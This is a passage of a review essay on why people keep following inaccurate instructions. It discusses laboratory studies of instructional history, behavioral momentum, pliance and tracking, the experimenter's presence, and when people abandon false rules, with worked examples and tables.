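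How much a run of failures weakens a student's tendency to follow an instruction depends on which record she judges it by. Suppose she has followed 1,000 instructions, 950 of them with good results, and "press fast" then fails 20 times in a row. If she judges by her whole record, the success rate has only fallen from 95% to 93%. If she counts only those 20 tries, it is zero. Past rewards can therefore explain persistence only if people treat a failing instruction as one of a very large group, at least for a while.

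### Building a history in the laboratory

If people learn to follow instructions, changing the rewards for following them should change how readily they do so. In Newman's study, the six students who earned a token for every right choice obeyed when obeying earned tokens and disobeyed when it didn't. Galizio's loss-avoidance experiments also show that people can stop following instructions that cost them money.

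Other researchers have given people a history of true or false instructions and looked at how it affects their response to the next instruction. They often use a matching task, in which participants see a sample figure and choose which of several others goes with it. Ferreira Perez, Dutra dos Reis and Graças de Souza classify a 1996 study by Martínez-Sánchez and Ribes-Iñesta as one that keeps the contingencies constant and varies the rules, the reverse of the standard experiment. The advantage is that if the correct choice stays the same while the instructions go from true to false, any change in people's choices must come from past or present instructions or from practice.

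Martinez and Tamayo (2005), in *Interactions of contingencies, instructional accuracy, and instructional history in conditional discrimination*, divided 40 students among four instructional histories. Some students went from true instructions to false ones, and some from false to true. For the others, the instructions stayed true or false, but the experimenters changed which choice was correct. This design can separate the effect of a change in the instructions' reliability from the difficulty that any new task causes.

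A later experiment gave participants more time to build up a history with instructions. In *Differential effects of instructions and consequences on human conditional discrimination performance*, ten people received true instructions for three phases and false ones in the fourth, while ten others received false instructions for three phases and then true ones. If past rewards matter, the first group should tend to trust the false instructions and the second group to doubt the true ones. The experiment found effects of history for both instructions and feedback, but most participants followed their instructions closely enough to override the contingencies.

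The effects of history are good evidence for this explanation, because the experimenters created the histories. The strong instructional control in most participants is harder to interpret. Perhaps three phases of an experiment cannot undo twenty years of experience, but the other explanations could also account for that control.

Martínez Sánchez, Herrera Aragón and Pérez Fernández (2025), in *Instructional Control*, compared people given congruent or incongruent instructions with people given feedback or no feedback. After each phase, everyone took a test with new figures, minimal instructions and no feedback. Nine of the ten people in the feedback group did markedly better than those without feedback, so people could learn the task from its consequences. Instructions nevertheless controlled choices in both the congruent and incongruent groups.

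### Choosing between two rules

If rule-following is learned like other behavior, a person who can follow only one of two rules should favor the one that has earned more rewards. David Ruiz Méndez tested this in *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice* (2024). Eight students earned money by clicking one of two treasure chests. One rule might be to click the left chest when a circle on the screen was red, and the other to click the right chest when it was blue. Following one rule made a reward available every 10 seconds on average, and following the other made one available every 60 seconds.

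During training, the students followed both rules almost without exception and equally faithfully, despite the sixfold difference in rewards. They even kept to the poorer rule in one-minute periods when it earned nothing. In the test, the circle flickered between red and blue every 0.4 seconds, so both rules applied at once, and neither chest gave any rewards. Six of the eight students favored the chest that went with the richer rule, and the other two were close to indifferent. The median share of clicks on the richer rule's chest was 71%, compared with the 86% expected if the students had divided their clicks in the same proportion as the rewards. When the circle was absent, they had no consistent preference.

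We would expect this if the students were choosing between rules according to what each had earned. But Ruiz Méndez repeated the experiment with eight students who had received no rules, and seven of them also favored the richer chest, with a median share of 90%. The students in the first experiment may therefore have forgotten the rules during the test and simply clicked where the money had been. Ruiz Méndez acknowledges that he cannot tell which happened, so the experiment is consistent with the idea that reward rates govern rule-following but does not establish it.

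### Behavioral momentum

Past rewards might do more than make people likely to follow a rule. They might also make the behavior harder to disturb. In 1983, Nevin, Mandell and Atak proposed an analogy with physics, in which a heavy object loses less speed than a light one when the same force acts against it. Response rate corresponds to speed, and anything that interferes with responding corresponds to the force. The rate of reinforcement corresponds to mass. The usual formula is

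log(Bₓ/B₀) = −*x* / *r*ᵃ

where B₀ is the response rate before the disruption, Bₓ the rate during it, *x* the size of the disruption, and *r* the rate of reinforcement in that situation. The exponent *a* determines how much extra rewards add to the "mass", and researchers often put it at about 0.5.

Suppose someone sorts 20 red plates and 20 blue plates a minute, and earns 4 rewards a minute for the red and 1 for the blue. Then a television comes on, with *x* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5.

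- **Red plates:** the logarithm is −0.3/√4 = −0.15, so the sorter keeps 71% of her speed, or about 14 plates a minute.
- **Blue plates:** the logarithm is −0.3/√1 = −0.3, so she keeps 50%, or 10 plates a minute.

The example resembles a 1990 experiment by Mace and colleagues that Podlesnik and Chase describe. Adults with intellectual disabilities sorted dinnerware of different colors, and a video slowed them less when they sorted the color that earned more frequent rewards.

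We can treat an instruction as a signal that has been present when a person earned many rewards. Responding to it should then have more mass than responding established by only a few sessions of earning points, so the same disruption should slow it less.

#### Sums and situation comedies

Podlesnik and Chase tested this by playing television comedies to students who were working for points. They first needed students whom a comedy would distract. Of 24 recruits, 14 did not learn the preliminary task in time and 4 worked just as fast with a comedy on. The researchers sorted the other 6 into three pairs, matching students whom the comedy had slowed by similar amounts.

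The students then solved simple addition problems. A point worth 5 cents became available every 30 seconds on average, and the next correct answer earned it. The experimenters shaped one member of each pair and gave the other instructions, including one to answer about once every so many seconds, a pace copied from the partner's steady speed. Both students therefore had the same target speed and schedule when the comedies came back on.

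| Pair | Speed kept in the preliminary test, shaped student | Speed kept in the preliminary test, instructed student | Later sessions in which the instructed student kept more speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 93% | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 87% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 77% | 87% | 5 of 5 |

The instructed student resisted the comedy better in 14 of 15 sessions. Podlesnik and Chase concluded that instructed behavior can be stronger than shaped behavior, and they attributed its strength to the students' long history of being rewarded for following instructions.

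The result is consistent but not conclusive. The 15 sessions come from only three pairs, so one unusually distractible student could account for five of them. In the third pair, the comedy had already slowed the shaped student more than their partner before anyone received instructions about the sums.

There is also a simpler explanation, based on the payoffs. No one could earn much more than 2 points a minute, or $6 an hour, and the six students earned between $5.64 and $5.98. A student who slowed from 36 answers a minute to 25 while watching the comedy would have lost about a dime an hour, so slowing down was a sensible choice for the shaped students. But the instructed students were told on screen throughout that to earn points they should answer at the stated pace, so they had reason to think that slowing down would cost them money. They may have kept their pace during the comedy because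 they believed the instruction, which would explain their persistence without assuming that their behavior had any special strength.

Resisting a distraction is also different from persisting after a schedule change. The instruction is still correct while a comedy plays, and a student who ignores the comedy keeps earning. Podlesnik and Chase did not change the schedule, and they say that further experiments are needed to test whether the same principles govern both kinds of persistence. They suggest measuring both in the same people. If the students who resisted the comedy best were also the slowest to adjust to a new schedule, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

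Extinction is a further problem because it removes the rewards that gave the behavior its mass. The more regular the rewards were, the easier it is to notice that they have stopped, so later versions of the momentum formula add a term for the change itself. Similarly, someone whose instructions have always been right may notice the first wrong one more readily than someone whose instructions have usually been right, who may put it down to bad luck. A richer history could therefore make people abandon a rule sooner in extinction, even if it makes them harder to distract.

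### Do people with different habits differ?

If persistence comes from past rewards for following rules, people with different histories should differ in how long they persist. Wulfert, Greenway and colleagues tested something close to this in 1994 by giving people a questionnaire about personal rigidity. Podlesnik and Chase report that high and low scorers both followed accurate instructions, but high scorers were more likely to keep following them once they became inaccurate. This fits the history explanation well, because the groups differed only when following the instructions was no longer rewarded. Wulfert and colleagues suggested that rigidity comes mainly from a history of complying with instructions.

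But a rigidity score does not measure how often a person was rewarded for following rules. She may score high because her parents were strict, because she was born cautious, or because she dislikes uncertainty. Any of these could make her slow to give up an instruction, but only the first involves past rewards for obeying.

*The Role of Dispositional Rule-Following and Metaphors About Psychological Flexibility*, a 2025 study by Grace Lyons and Robert Zettle, used two questionnaires about rule-following itself. One measures pliance (following rules for approval) and the other measures tracking (following rules for their results). The tracking questionnaire includes the item "I make decisions based on my experience and not what others say."

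The 105 students began with 200 points and could click a single button for 20 minutes. They lost a point for about every tenth click. A click that came at least 15 seconds after the previous one earned 5 points, and any earlier click restarted the timer. A student who clicked twice a second would have lost all 200 points in about 17 minutes, while one who clicked every 16 seconds would have finished with about 567. Each point was a chance to win a $15 gift card. The experimenter left the room, and two raters later judged from each student's points whether the student had gone from losing points to steadily gaining them.

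| Questionnaire scores | Students who learned to gain points |
|---|---|
| Low on following rules for approval, low on following them for results | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Low for approval, high for results | 25 of 31 (81%) |
| High for approval, low for results | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| High for approval, high for results | 18 of 21 (86%) |

Students who followed rules for their results did better overall, at 83% against 64%. Students who scored high on following rules for approval also did slightly better, at 80% against 67%, but the difference was not significant. This goes against the simplest form of the history explanation, in which people with the strongest habit of pleasing others are the least sensitive to consequences. Students who reported little rule-following of either kind did worst.

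The study is a weak test of persistence, however, because nobody told the students how fast to click. Their goal was to finish with as many points as possible, and some had heard a story about a plant that suffers from too much water, which hinted at clicking slowly. No instruction worked at first and then stopped working. A strong habit of following instructions might have helped these students attend to the goal, but it might have held them back if the experimenter had told them to click fast. In Wulfert and colleagues' study, people with high and low scores also behaved alike until the instructions became inaccurate.

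Lyons and Zettle also divided the students at the median on each questionnaire, so students with nearly the same score could end up in different groups. The group that did worst had only 20 members. Lyons and Zettle suggest that some of these students may have had a habit of doing the opposite of what rules require, but they did not measure this habit.

### Can an unobserved history explain anything?

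When nobody has observed a student's past rewards, researchers can assume a history that fits any result. They can attribute persistence to many rewards for obedience, and adjustment to fewer rewards or to her having learned to check whether instructions work.

The momentum formula doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose that during a comedy a shaped student keeps 70% of her speed and an instructed student keeps 90%. With *a* at 0.5, the formula implies that the instructed student's behavior is as strong as if it had earned rewards about 11 times as often. That figure comes entirely from how fast the students did sums, not from any measurement of their histories. Podlesnik and Chase did not measure their students' histories either, but assumed that a long history of rewards for following rules, together with the instructions, had caused the difference.

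Almost everyone has probably been rewarded for following instructions while growing up. But this applies equally to the students who persist and the students who adjust, so it cannot explain the difference between them. To explain that difference, researchers need to know how people's histories differ before they observe their behavior. The best way is to create the histories in the laboratory. Another is to compare people of different ages, because older people have usually had more years of rewards for following instructions. In Decker and colleagues' mousehole experiment, the false hint biased children and adolescents less than adults, as would be expected if past rewards cause persistence. Brain maturation could also produce this result, so comparing ages is not enough to show which explanation is right.

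The explanation does make predictions that could fail. These findings would count against it:

- **Reliability makes no difference.** After many false instructions from an experimenter, people follow the next one as readily as people who have had only true ones.
- **Reward rates make no difference.** Podlesnik and Chase propose giving shaped students more frequent points, which should make them harder to distract, and giving instructed students fewer, which should make them easier to distract. If neither change had any effect, past rewards would not be what makes instructed behavior resistant.
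- **The source makes no difference.** People persist just as long with an instruction from a source that has never been useful to them as with one from a source that usually has.

The experiments on true and false instructions are evidence against the first possibility, though they involved matching figures rather than speed of pressing. The 18 students in Newman's main experiment presumably had similar histories of following instructions, but only the six who earned a token for every right choice adjusted to the accuracy of the instructions. Past rewards for following instructions may explain why students trust them at first, but cannot explain why those six differed from the other twelve.

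## Are participants trying to please the experimenter?

Some participants probably keep following the instruction because of the experimenter who gave it. The experimenter designed the task, will see the results and often pays the participants at the end. A student who keeps pressing fast after the points stop may want to avoid an awkward conversation about why she ignored the instruction.

Participants may care what the experimenter thinks because they have been rewarded for obedience all their lives. But a general habit of following instructions should operate whether or not the experimenter is there, whereas a wish to please should weaken when the experimenter leaves or cannot find out what they did, even though their history is the same.

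Experiments support this prediction only in part. The mere presence of an experimenter has had inconsistent effects, while orders and reprimands have had larger ones. Some people keep following a useless instruction even when they are alone and losing money.

### Two ways to please an experimenter

In 1962, Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what the researcher expects to find. Kissi, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Moderating Impact of Plys and Tracks on the Insensitivity Effect*, cite Orne for the possibility that people who have worked out a study's aim try to meet the experimenter's expectations in order to seem like good participants.

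The other way is pliance, in which the participant needs no theory about the study. She does as she was told because she expects obedience to have social consequences. *Ensuring Effective Public Health Communication* gives the example of a teacher who tells a child that she can play tomorrow only if she finishes today's schoolwork, and adds that the consequence can also be implied, as long as the listener can infer it.

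Demand characteristics can shorten persistence as well as prolong it, depending on what participants guess the study is about, while pliance should only prolong it. Suppose a student has read "press fast" and notices that her points have stopped. If she guesses that the study is about whether people notice changes, she can help the researcher by slowing down. If she guesses that it is about obedience, she can help by carrying on. If she only wants to avoid trouble, she will carry on whatever the study is about.

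### Does it matter whether anyone is watching?

Barrett, Deitz and colleagues (1987), in *The Effects of Programmed Contingencies and Social Conditions on Response Stereotypy*, had people move a lighted square from the top left to the bottom right of a 5 × 5 grid. At first, any route earned a reward, and 65% of the participants in the first experiment settled into stereotyped routes. The experimenters then told participants to vary their routes and rewarded only routes that differed from the last ten. In the third phase, any route earned a reward again, but the instruction to vary remained on the screen.

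In *Effects of Monitoring and Verbal Praises on Instruction-Following* (do Carmo, Costa and colleagues, 2022), an experimenter stayed in the room with one group of students while the other group worked alone. In the third phase, the watched students varied their routes more. They gave up almost nothing by obeying, however, since a new route earned as much as an old one. In a second experiment, the third phase was extinction, and the watched participants kept responding at higher rates than those working alone. Being watched might explain why people go on pressing in extinction, which lack of contact with the new schedule could not explain.

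The cleanest test of the prediction is a 2012 experiment by Kroger-Costa and Abreu-Rodrigues. Students first worked on a DRL schedule and a fixed-ratio schedule. Some had no instructions, and two other groups had false ones. The instructed groups largely learned to disregard their instructions, since they pressed more slowly on the DRL schedule than on the ratio schedule, as the uninstructed students did. Everyone then moved to a fixed-interval schedule, and the instructed groups read, falsely, that reinforcement depended on pressing fast. The experimenter stayed in the room with only one of these two groups.

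The watched students pressed faster and less efficiently than both the instructed students who were alone and the students without instructions. In both instructed groups, following the experimenter's instructions had recently not been rewarded, so this history cannot explain the difference between them. But fast pressing on an interval schedule wastes only effort, so the watched students did not have to give up points to please the experimenter.

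#### When obeying costs money

Following the instruction cost participants more in the experiment by do Carmo and colleagues. Twelve students could earn a point with every click that met a 5-second DRL requirement, meaning that it came at least 5 seconds after the previous click. Before each session, the experimenter handed them a sheet that read "You must press the button rapidly to gain points", and they read it aloud. This instruction was false from the start. In each 10-minute session, the experimenter sat beside the student for one 5-minute half and left the room for the other. Each half offered up to 60 points, worth about $1.70.

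For six of the students, the experimenter also praised obedience while she was in the room. Every 10 to 30 seconds, she said "very good!" or "perfect!" after the next click that came too soon to earn a point.

- **Without praise:** One student kept to the instruction in every session, and another did so for six sessions. Three earned few points in the first two to four sessions and then slowed down. One pressed slowly from the beginning.
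- **With praise:** Three students kept to the instruction in every session. The other three gave it up after one, two and five sessions.

Do Carmo and colleagues counted students as following the instruction if they earned no more than a quarter of the available points. Four of the twelve met that standard throughout, even in the halves when they were alone, and gave up at least $1.25 every five minutes.

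The experimenter's presence made little difference. In the first few sessions, three of the praised students and one or two of the others pressed faster while she was in the room. By the last sessions, everyone pressed at about the same speed whether or not she was there. Because each student was compared with themselves, this is strong evidence against an effect of mere presence, but it is weaker evidence against social influence in general. The experimenter presented the instruction again in the break between the halves and said she would be back in five minutes, and do Carmo and colleagues suggest that the effects of praise may have carried over into the time alone.

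Other studies have also found little effect of presence:

- Albuquerque, Paracampo and Albuquerque (2004), in *Analyzing the Role of Social Variables and Programmed Consequences in Instruction-Following*, gave 12 children a matching task in which the correct choice was reversed twice. Ten of them dropped the instruction each time it became false, whether or not an observer was there.
- Ramos and colleagues (2015), as do Carmo and colleagues describe them, had students alternate between two fixed-interval schedules, with an observer present in only one. The students followed the instruction equally in both.
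- Saldanha (2016), in *The effect of instruction and monitoring on the rate of response*, compared watched and unwatched pressing on a fixed-interval schedule and in extinction. Watching made no systematic difference to people with a false instruction. People with minimal instructions tended to press faster when nobody was watching, especially in extinction.

In the two experiments where presence clearly increased obedience, the only drawback of obeying was the effort it took. The same was true in Ramos's and Saldanha's experiments, where presence did not increase obedience, so the drawbacks of obeying cannot fully explain why the results differ.

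An observer's behavior seems to matter more. In experiments by Donadeli and Strapasson (2015), 24 students did a matching task with true and false instructions. Monitoring made them more likely to follow the instructions, but they kept following false ones only when the observer reprimanded them for disobeying, with remarks such as "Remember that I asked you to click on Diagonal 1." Changing the size of the task's rewards had no effect. This complicates a point in Kissi and colleagues' review, which cites the study for the idea that insensitivity is less likely when abandoning the rule has better consequences than following it, because the consequences that affected behavior in these experiments were social.

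### Orders, descriptions and suggestions

In 2018, Kissi and colleagues kept the experimenter out of the room and varied the wording of the instruction. Participants saw a sample such as TTT and chose which of three other strings went with it. In the first three blocks of 20 trials, the string most like the sample earned a point and the others lost one. In the last three blocks, only the string least like the sample earned a point, and participants were not told of the change. They received €7 or course credit regardless of their score.

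The order group read that the researcher wanted them to choose the most similar string and could check their responses over Wi-Fi. The description group read that choosing the most similar string was the way to gain points. Both groups reread their instruction before every block, including blocks where it no longer worked. The third group had to learn by trial and error. The table shows how many people still chose the most similar string on more than a third of trials after the reversal.

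| Block after the reversal | Order | Description | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 of 15 (87%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Second | 14 of 15 (93%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Third | 14 of 15 (93%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

A person who obeyed on all 120 trials would have gained 60 points and then lost them all. Twelve of the 15 people in the order group made the obedient choice on every trial of the final block.

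The reversal made the description false but left the order in force, because the researcher still wanted people to choose the most similar string and kept saying so. A participant who carried on was doing the job she had accepted, for the same €7 as everyone else, so it would be odd to say that she had failed to learn something. The experiment therefore shows that an order can outweigh points that are worth nothing. It doesn't show whether the order itself or the threat of monitoring was responsible, because participants received both together, as Kissi and colleagues acknowledge.

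Their questions at the end also help separate pliance from demand characteristics. Ten people in the order group and nine in the description group said the study was about how far people stick to inaccurate rules. The groups guessed the aim about equally often but persisted at very different rates, so guessing cannot account for much of the difference. It may have contributed to persistence in both groups, although nobody knows whether people formed the guess during the task or only when they read the question. When asked why they had chosen the most similar string, ten people in the order group but only five in the description group said they had been told to.

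#### Rules of one's own

The uninstructed group also had rules. Eleven of its 13 members correctly described how to earn points in the first half, and nine did so for the second. Yet by the second block after the reversal, only three were still mostly choosing the old way. This bears on the earlier question of why an experimenter's rule would control behavior more strongly than a rule the participant made up. Participants may feel freer to drop their own rule because doing so doesn't let anyone down.

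The rival explanation is that people trust the experimenter to know the task better than they do, which doesn't require any wish to please. The description group's results fit this explanation, because that group persisted more than the uninstructed one though it had received no order. The difference was statistically significant in the second block after the reversal but not in the third (p = 0.09).

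#### "You must" and "you might consider"

Kissi and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, by Miller and colleagues (2014) and Henley and colleagues (2017), in which the instructions differed only in whether they began with "you must" or "you might consider". In both, people kept following the command more than the suggestion after the instructions stopped being the best advice.

Miller and colleagues' participants earned points for money by choosing between a fixed-time schedule, with the same wait for every point, and a progressive-time schedule, with a wait that grows. For example, the fixed wait might be 60 seconds, while the progressive wait starts at 0, grows by 4 seconds with each point it delivers and returns to 0 whenever the person takes the fixed option. The best pattern is then to take the progressive option five times and the fixed option once, which earns six points in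 100 seconds. If the experimenter raises the step from 4 seconds to 20, the same pattern takes 260 seconds, or about 43 seconds a point, while switching after two progressive choices would take about 27 seconds a point.

Miller and colleagues varied the progressive schedule in this way but kept the instructions the same. When following the instructed pattern became less profitable, the group given a command followed it more closely than the group given a suggestion. The points were worth money, unlike those in Kissi and colleagues' experiment, so the wording of the instructions affected how much money people gave up.

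The wording may also affect participants through what it implies about the pattern, not only through social pressure. "You might consider" implies that there could be a better pattern, while "you must" suggests there isn't one. A participant who cared only about the money would therefore have more reason to experiment after reading the suggestion. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare a confident description that participants are free to ignore ("This is certainly the best pattern, but do as you like") with an order that expresses uncertainty ("I don't know if this is the best pattern, but you must use it").

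Two other experiments varied whether the experimenter knew which instruction a participant had. According to Kissi and colleagues, Baruch and colleagues (2007) and McAuliffe and colleagues (2014) had people draw an instruction at random from a container. Some read it aloud to the experimenter and learned that she would monitor them. Others read it silently, so she could not tell whether they obeyed. Baruch and colleagues found no difference between the groups. McAuliffe and colleagues found a difference only among participants with symptoms of depression, who kept following the instruction if they had read it aloud and tended to adjust if they had read it silently. This tests pliance better than changing the wording does, and it gives the explanation less support.

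### Do people who want approval persist longer?

If pliance causes persistence, people who generally follow rules for approval should be slower to abandon a rule. Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz (2026), in *Rule-based insensitivity to contingencies according to self-reported generalized pliance/tracking*, recruited 90 people who reported either strong general pliance or strong general tracking (following rules for the results the rules describe). All of them did a matching task. One condition gave only general instructions, and the other also explicitly stated how to respond correctly.

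In Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz's study, participants given the explicit statement adjusted less when the contingencies changed, as in earlier studies. But those high in pliance adjusted no worse than those high in tracking. Lyons and Zettle's 2025 study had a similar result, but its participants weren't told how to respond. Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz's result is stronger evidence against the prediction that people high in pliance adjust worse, because participants in one of their two conditions were told how to respond.

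A possible reason is that participants high in pliance were more motivated both to follow the instructions and to earn points, since someone who wants the experimenter's approval may think that a high score will win it. Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz suggest that the first motive makes such people less sensitive to the change and the second makes them more sensitive. This is plausible, but it means that a questionnaire about pliance cannot predict persistence unless researchers also know whether the participant thinks the experimenter would rather see obedience or points.

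Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz also asked participants how they had understood the instructions, which the eleven studies in the review's vote count had not done. About a third of the people who received general instructions believed they had been given a criterion for responding, and they behaved like those who actually had one. Nobody had ordered them to respond in a particular way, but their persistence may have been obedience to an order they thought they had received.

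### Alone and losing money

The social explanation is in most difficulty when people persist with no experimenter in the room and money at stake. The 2020 review seems to offer plenty of such cases, since five of the seven studies that reported on the experimenter's presence had the experimenter absent. Most of them turn out to be unsuitable:

- Baruch and colleagues paid money but had no uninstructed group.
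- Svartdal's 1995 experiment used sounds and lights instead of money, and its results could not be counted as a vote either way.
- Kissi and colleagues' 2018 experiment gave points with no cash value.
- Dixon, Hayes and Aban (2000) gave chips that participants could exchange for extra course credit.

Of the seven studies, only the 1986 study of instructions and extinction by Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues used money, kept the experimenter out of the room and included an uninstructed comparison group. The instructed students persisted more than the uninstructed ones, which a real audience in the room cannot explain. But the final session was extinction, so the students who kept pressing lost no money by it.

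The behavior of the four students in do Carmo and colleagues' experiment who clicked fast throughout is harder to explain, because slowing down would have earned them money at any time. Three of them had been praised for clicking fast, but the fourth had not. An explanation based on the experimenter's physical presence fails for at least that student.

### An audience in the mind

Defenders of the social explanation can reply that a participant can worry about the experimenter without seeing her. The computer records every response, and the experimenter will look at the record, or at least at the score, before paying. In do Carmo and colleagues' experiment, each session ended with the total on the screen and a message to call the experimenter. In Kissi and colleagues' experiment, the order group had read that the researcher was checking their responses from another room. Pliance depends on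 the consequences a person expects, so an imagined audience is enough to produce it.

The reply is reasonable, and researchers can partly test it by making the audience less and less credible. One group could work beside the experimenter, another in front of a camera, and a third on a computer that visibly stores nothing, with a sealed payment collected from a machine. If an imagined audience maintains persistence, persistence should decline from each group to the next. Researchers could also keep the audience but change what the experimenter wants, for example by having her say halfway through that she no longer minds how people press. Participants who had been pressing to please her should then be free to try something else, although the remark might also make them suspect that the schedule has changed.

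No test can remove the audience completely, because a participant who persists after every precaution might still be imagining a disappointed experimenter or parent. An explanation that allows this can fit any result. If an imagined experimenter is as influential as a real one, the explanation also no longer predicts that persistence depends on who is in the room, which is the prediction that distinguished it from a general habit of obedience.

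Kroger-Costa and Abreu-Rodrigues's results suggest that the imagined experimenter sometimes has much less influence. Like the uninstructed students, the instructed students who were alone pressed more slowly and efficiently than those who were watched, even though the computer was recording all of them.

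## Do people eventually abandon inaccurate rules?

Many people abandon inaccurate rules, usually once following the rule causes them a noticeable loss. People who lose money by obeying a false instruction tend to drop it, sometimes within minutes, while people who lose nothing may keep obeying for as long as the experiment lasts. Some apparent insensitivity may therefore be temporary or depend on conditions that an experimenter can change. The main evidence against this view comes from experiments in which the rule had worked well before it failed.

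### Paying for a false instruction

Galizio (1979), in *Contingency-shaped and rule-governed behavior*, had people work to avoid losing money rather than to earn it. He compared instructions that matched the schedule with instructions that didn't. People who followed a false instruction sometimes lost money and sometimes didn't.

Whether a false instruction does harm depends on the direction of the error. Suppose a participant loses 5 cents whenever a set time passes without a press, and each press or loss restarts the clock. She presses just in time to meet the interval stated on a sign.

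| What the sign says | What the schedule requires | Result each minute |
|---|---|---|
| Press every 60 seconds | A press every 10 seconds | Five losses, or 25 cents |
| Press every 10 seconds | A press every 60 seconds | No losses, five needless presses |
| Press every 10 seconds | Nothing, because there are no losses | No losses, six needless presses |

In the first case, the participant learns after ten seconds that the sign is wrong. In the other two, she presses and loses nothing, just as she would if the sign were right, so she cannot tell whether her pressing prevented a loss or there was no loss to prevent.

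Fujii and Okouchi (2017) explain in *Effects of Experimenter- and Participant-Delivered Instructions on Human Schedule Performance* that Galizio's participants kept following false instructions when doing so had no bad consequences. When it did, they stopped and began to respond as the schedule required.

Galizio argued that instructional control is itself a product of people's reinforcement histories, whereas other researchers had interpreted it as a limit on how far reinforcement controls human behavior. His results are a serious problem for the claim that instruction removes behavior from the control of its consequences, because if it did, the losses would have made no difference. Consequences can also strengthen obedience. Fox and Pietras (2013), cited by Fujii and Okouchi, found that people followed instructions more when they were penalized for departing from them.

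The results don't distinguish as well between the other explanations. Galizio's participants may have stopped following the instruction because it was losing them money, or because the losses showed them it was wrong. Separating these possibilities requires cases in which obeying loses money but nothing shows participants that it does.

### Knowing what else would work

In Fujii and Okouchi's experiment, eight students, working in pairs, first practiced a schedule that alternated between a fixed ratio and a DRL requirement, with a different signal for each. Nobody told them how fast to press. Over six sessions, the ratio rose from 5 presses to 25 and the required pause from 1 second to 5, and the students learned to press faster on the ratio schedule.

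One member of each pair then stayed on these schedules, with new signals. The experimenter told these four students that the way to increase their points was to press slowly, whatever the color on the screen. This was bad advice on the ratio schedule, where a student who pressed once every 5 seconds would take more than two minutes to complete 25 presses and would earn 1 yen in a four-minute period. At five presses a second, she would earn about 30 yen, or 36 cents.

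All four students pressed faster on the ratio schedule in every session, despite the instruction. Three of them pressed considerably more slowly in the first session than in later ones, so the false instruction seems to have affected them for about one session.

By contrast, in two 1986 experiments by Steven Hayes and colleagues on the same kind of schedule, only 5 of the 22 students told to press slowly pressed faster on the ratio schedule. Fujii and Okouchi suggest that the results differ because Hayes and colleagues gave the false instruction before the students had any experience of the schedules. In pilot work for a 1999 study, Okouchi had also noticed that people who read a false instruction first followed it, so he gave the instruction later.

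Practice matters because slow pressing on a ratio schedule still earns some points. A student who has never pressed fast earns a point every couple of minutes and has no reason to think this is a poor rate, but one who has practiced knows that she used to earn a point every few seconds.

In Shimoff and Matthews's low-rate experiment, students who kept pressing every 4 seconds after the requirement fell to 1 second gave up about 11 cents a minute, and five of the eight instructed students never sped up. Fujii and Okouchi's students would have given up about 9 cents a minute by obeying, and none of the four did so after the first session. The cost was similar, and 11 cents was worth more in 1980, but only Fujii and Okouchi's students had already learned what they would be missing. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in many ways, but it suggests that a cost matters mainly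 when people know about it.

#### False instructions that cost only effort

The other member of each pair moved to a fixed-interval 5-second schedule for both colors. The experimenter told these students to press rapidly when the square was red and slowly when it was green. Both speeds earned about the same, but a student who pressed five times a second made about 25 presses for each reward, although one would have been enough.

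Three of the four followed this instruction to the end of the condition, which lasted at least six sessions of about eight minutes. After nearly every session, they also wrote that rapid pressing earned points when the square was red. These three seem to have gone on believing the instruction, unlike some of Shimoff and Matthews's students, who described the schedule correctly but kept pressing as before.

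In another condition, the instructions came from the student's partner. After each session, each student wrote down how to earn points, and the experimenter gave the note to the partner. The partners were on different schedules, so the notes were often wrong for the person who received them. The students on the interval schedule read that they should press rapidly for one color and slowly for the other, which was nearly the same false instruction the experimenter gave. They pressed at different speeds in some of the early sessions, but by the last three sessions all four pressed at the same speed for both colors.

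When following a false rule only took extra effort, people abandoned it if it came from another student but mostly kept it if it came from the experimenter. One student who had already stopped following the partner's notes still followed the experimenter's instruction when it arrived, so dropping one false rule had not made the student skeptical of rules in general.

Fujii and Okouchi think pliance is a promising explanation, but they note that their results don't confirm it. The students may instead have trusted the experimenter to know the task better than another student did. When obeying put them at a disadvantage, the students pressed as the schedule required, regardless of who had told them to do otherwise.

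### Rules that go wrong by degrees

Many rules outside the laboratory are right most of the time or become wrong slowly. DeGrandpre and Buskist (1991) studied the first situation by telling people which of two keys to press for points and varying how often the instruction was right. Accuracy went from 0% to 50% to 100%, or the reverse, for two groups, and from 40% to 50% to 60%, or the reverse, for the other two.

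People followed the instructions more often when the instructions were more accurate. The instructions' accuracy in earlier conditions also affected how readily people followed them. DeGrandpre and Buskist concluded that the control comes from the contingencies of reinforcement rather than the instructions themselves, which is close to Galizio's view.

This adjustment is evidence of sensitivity, but following in proportion to accuracy is not the best strategy. Suppose that exactly one key pays each time. If the instruction is right with probability *p* and a person follows it with probability *f*, her chance of a point is

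*p* · *f* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *f*)

When instructions are right 60% of the time, a person who always follows them earns a point 60% of the time, while a person who follows 60% of them earns a point only 52% of the time. When they are right 40% of the time, always pressing the other key earns the most points. Instructions that are never right are as useful as instructions that are always right, because they identify the wrong key every time. When they are right half the time, following them and ignoring them earn the same on average, so a habit from earlier conditions can continue without losing points.

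A person who follows some instructions and ignores others will find out if their accuracy changes. Someone who always obeys will also find out when there are two keys and every correct choice is reinforced, because an unreinforced press on one key implies that the other would have worked. On Newman's irregular schedules, an unreinforced choice implied very little, and most of his students did not adjust.

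#### A good pattern that slowly becomes a bad one

Hackenberg and Joker (1994), in *Instructional versus schedule control of humans' choices in situations of diminishing returns*, studied a rule that gradually goes out of date. Their four participants chose between a fixed wait for a point and a growing one, a procedure that became the model for the experiments comparing "you must" with "you might consider". The instructions specified a pattern of choices that was good at first but slowly became a poor one as the schedule changed.

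The table shows how the losses from following the instructions add up in the earlier example, where the fixed wait is 60 seconds and the instructed pattern is five growing waits followed by one fixed wait. The figures are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

| Growth in the wait after each point | Seconds per point, instructed pattern | Seconds per point, best pattern | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
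| 4 seconds | 16.7 | 16.7 | None |
| 5 seconds | 18.3 | 18.0 | 2% |
| 8 seconds | 23.3 | 21.0 | 11% |
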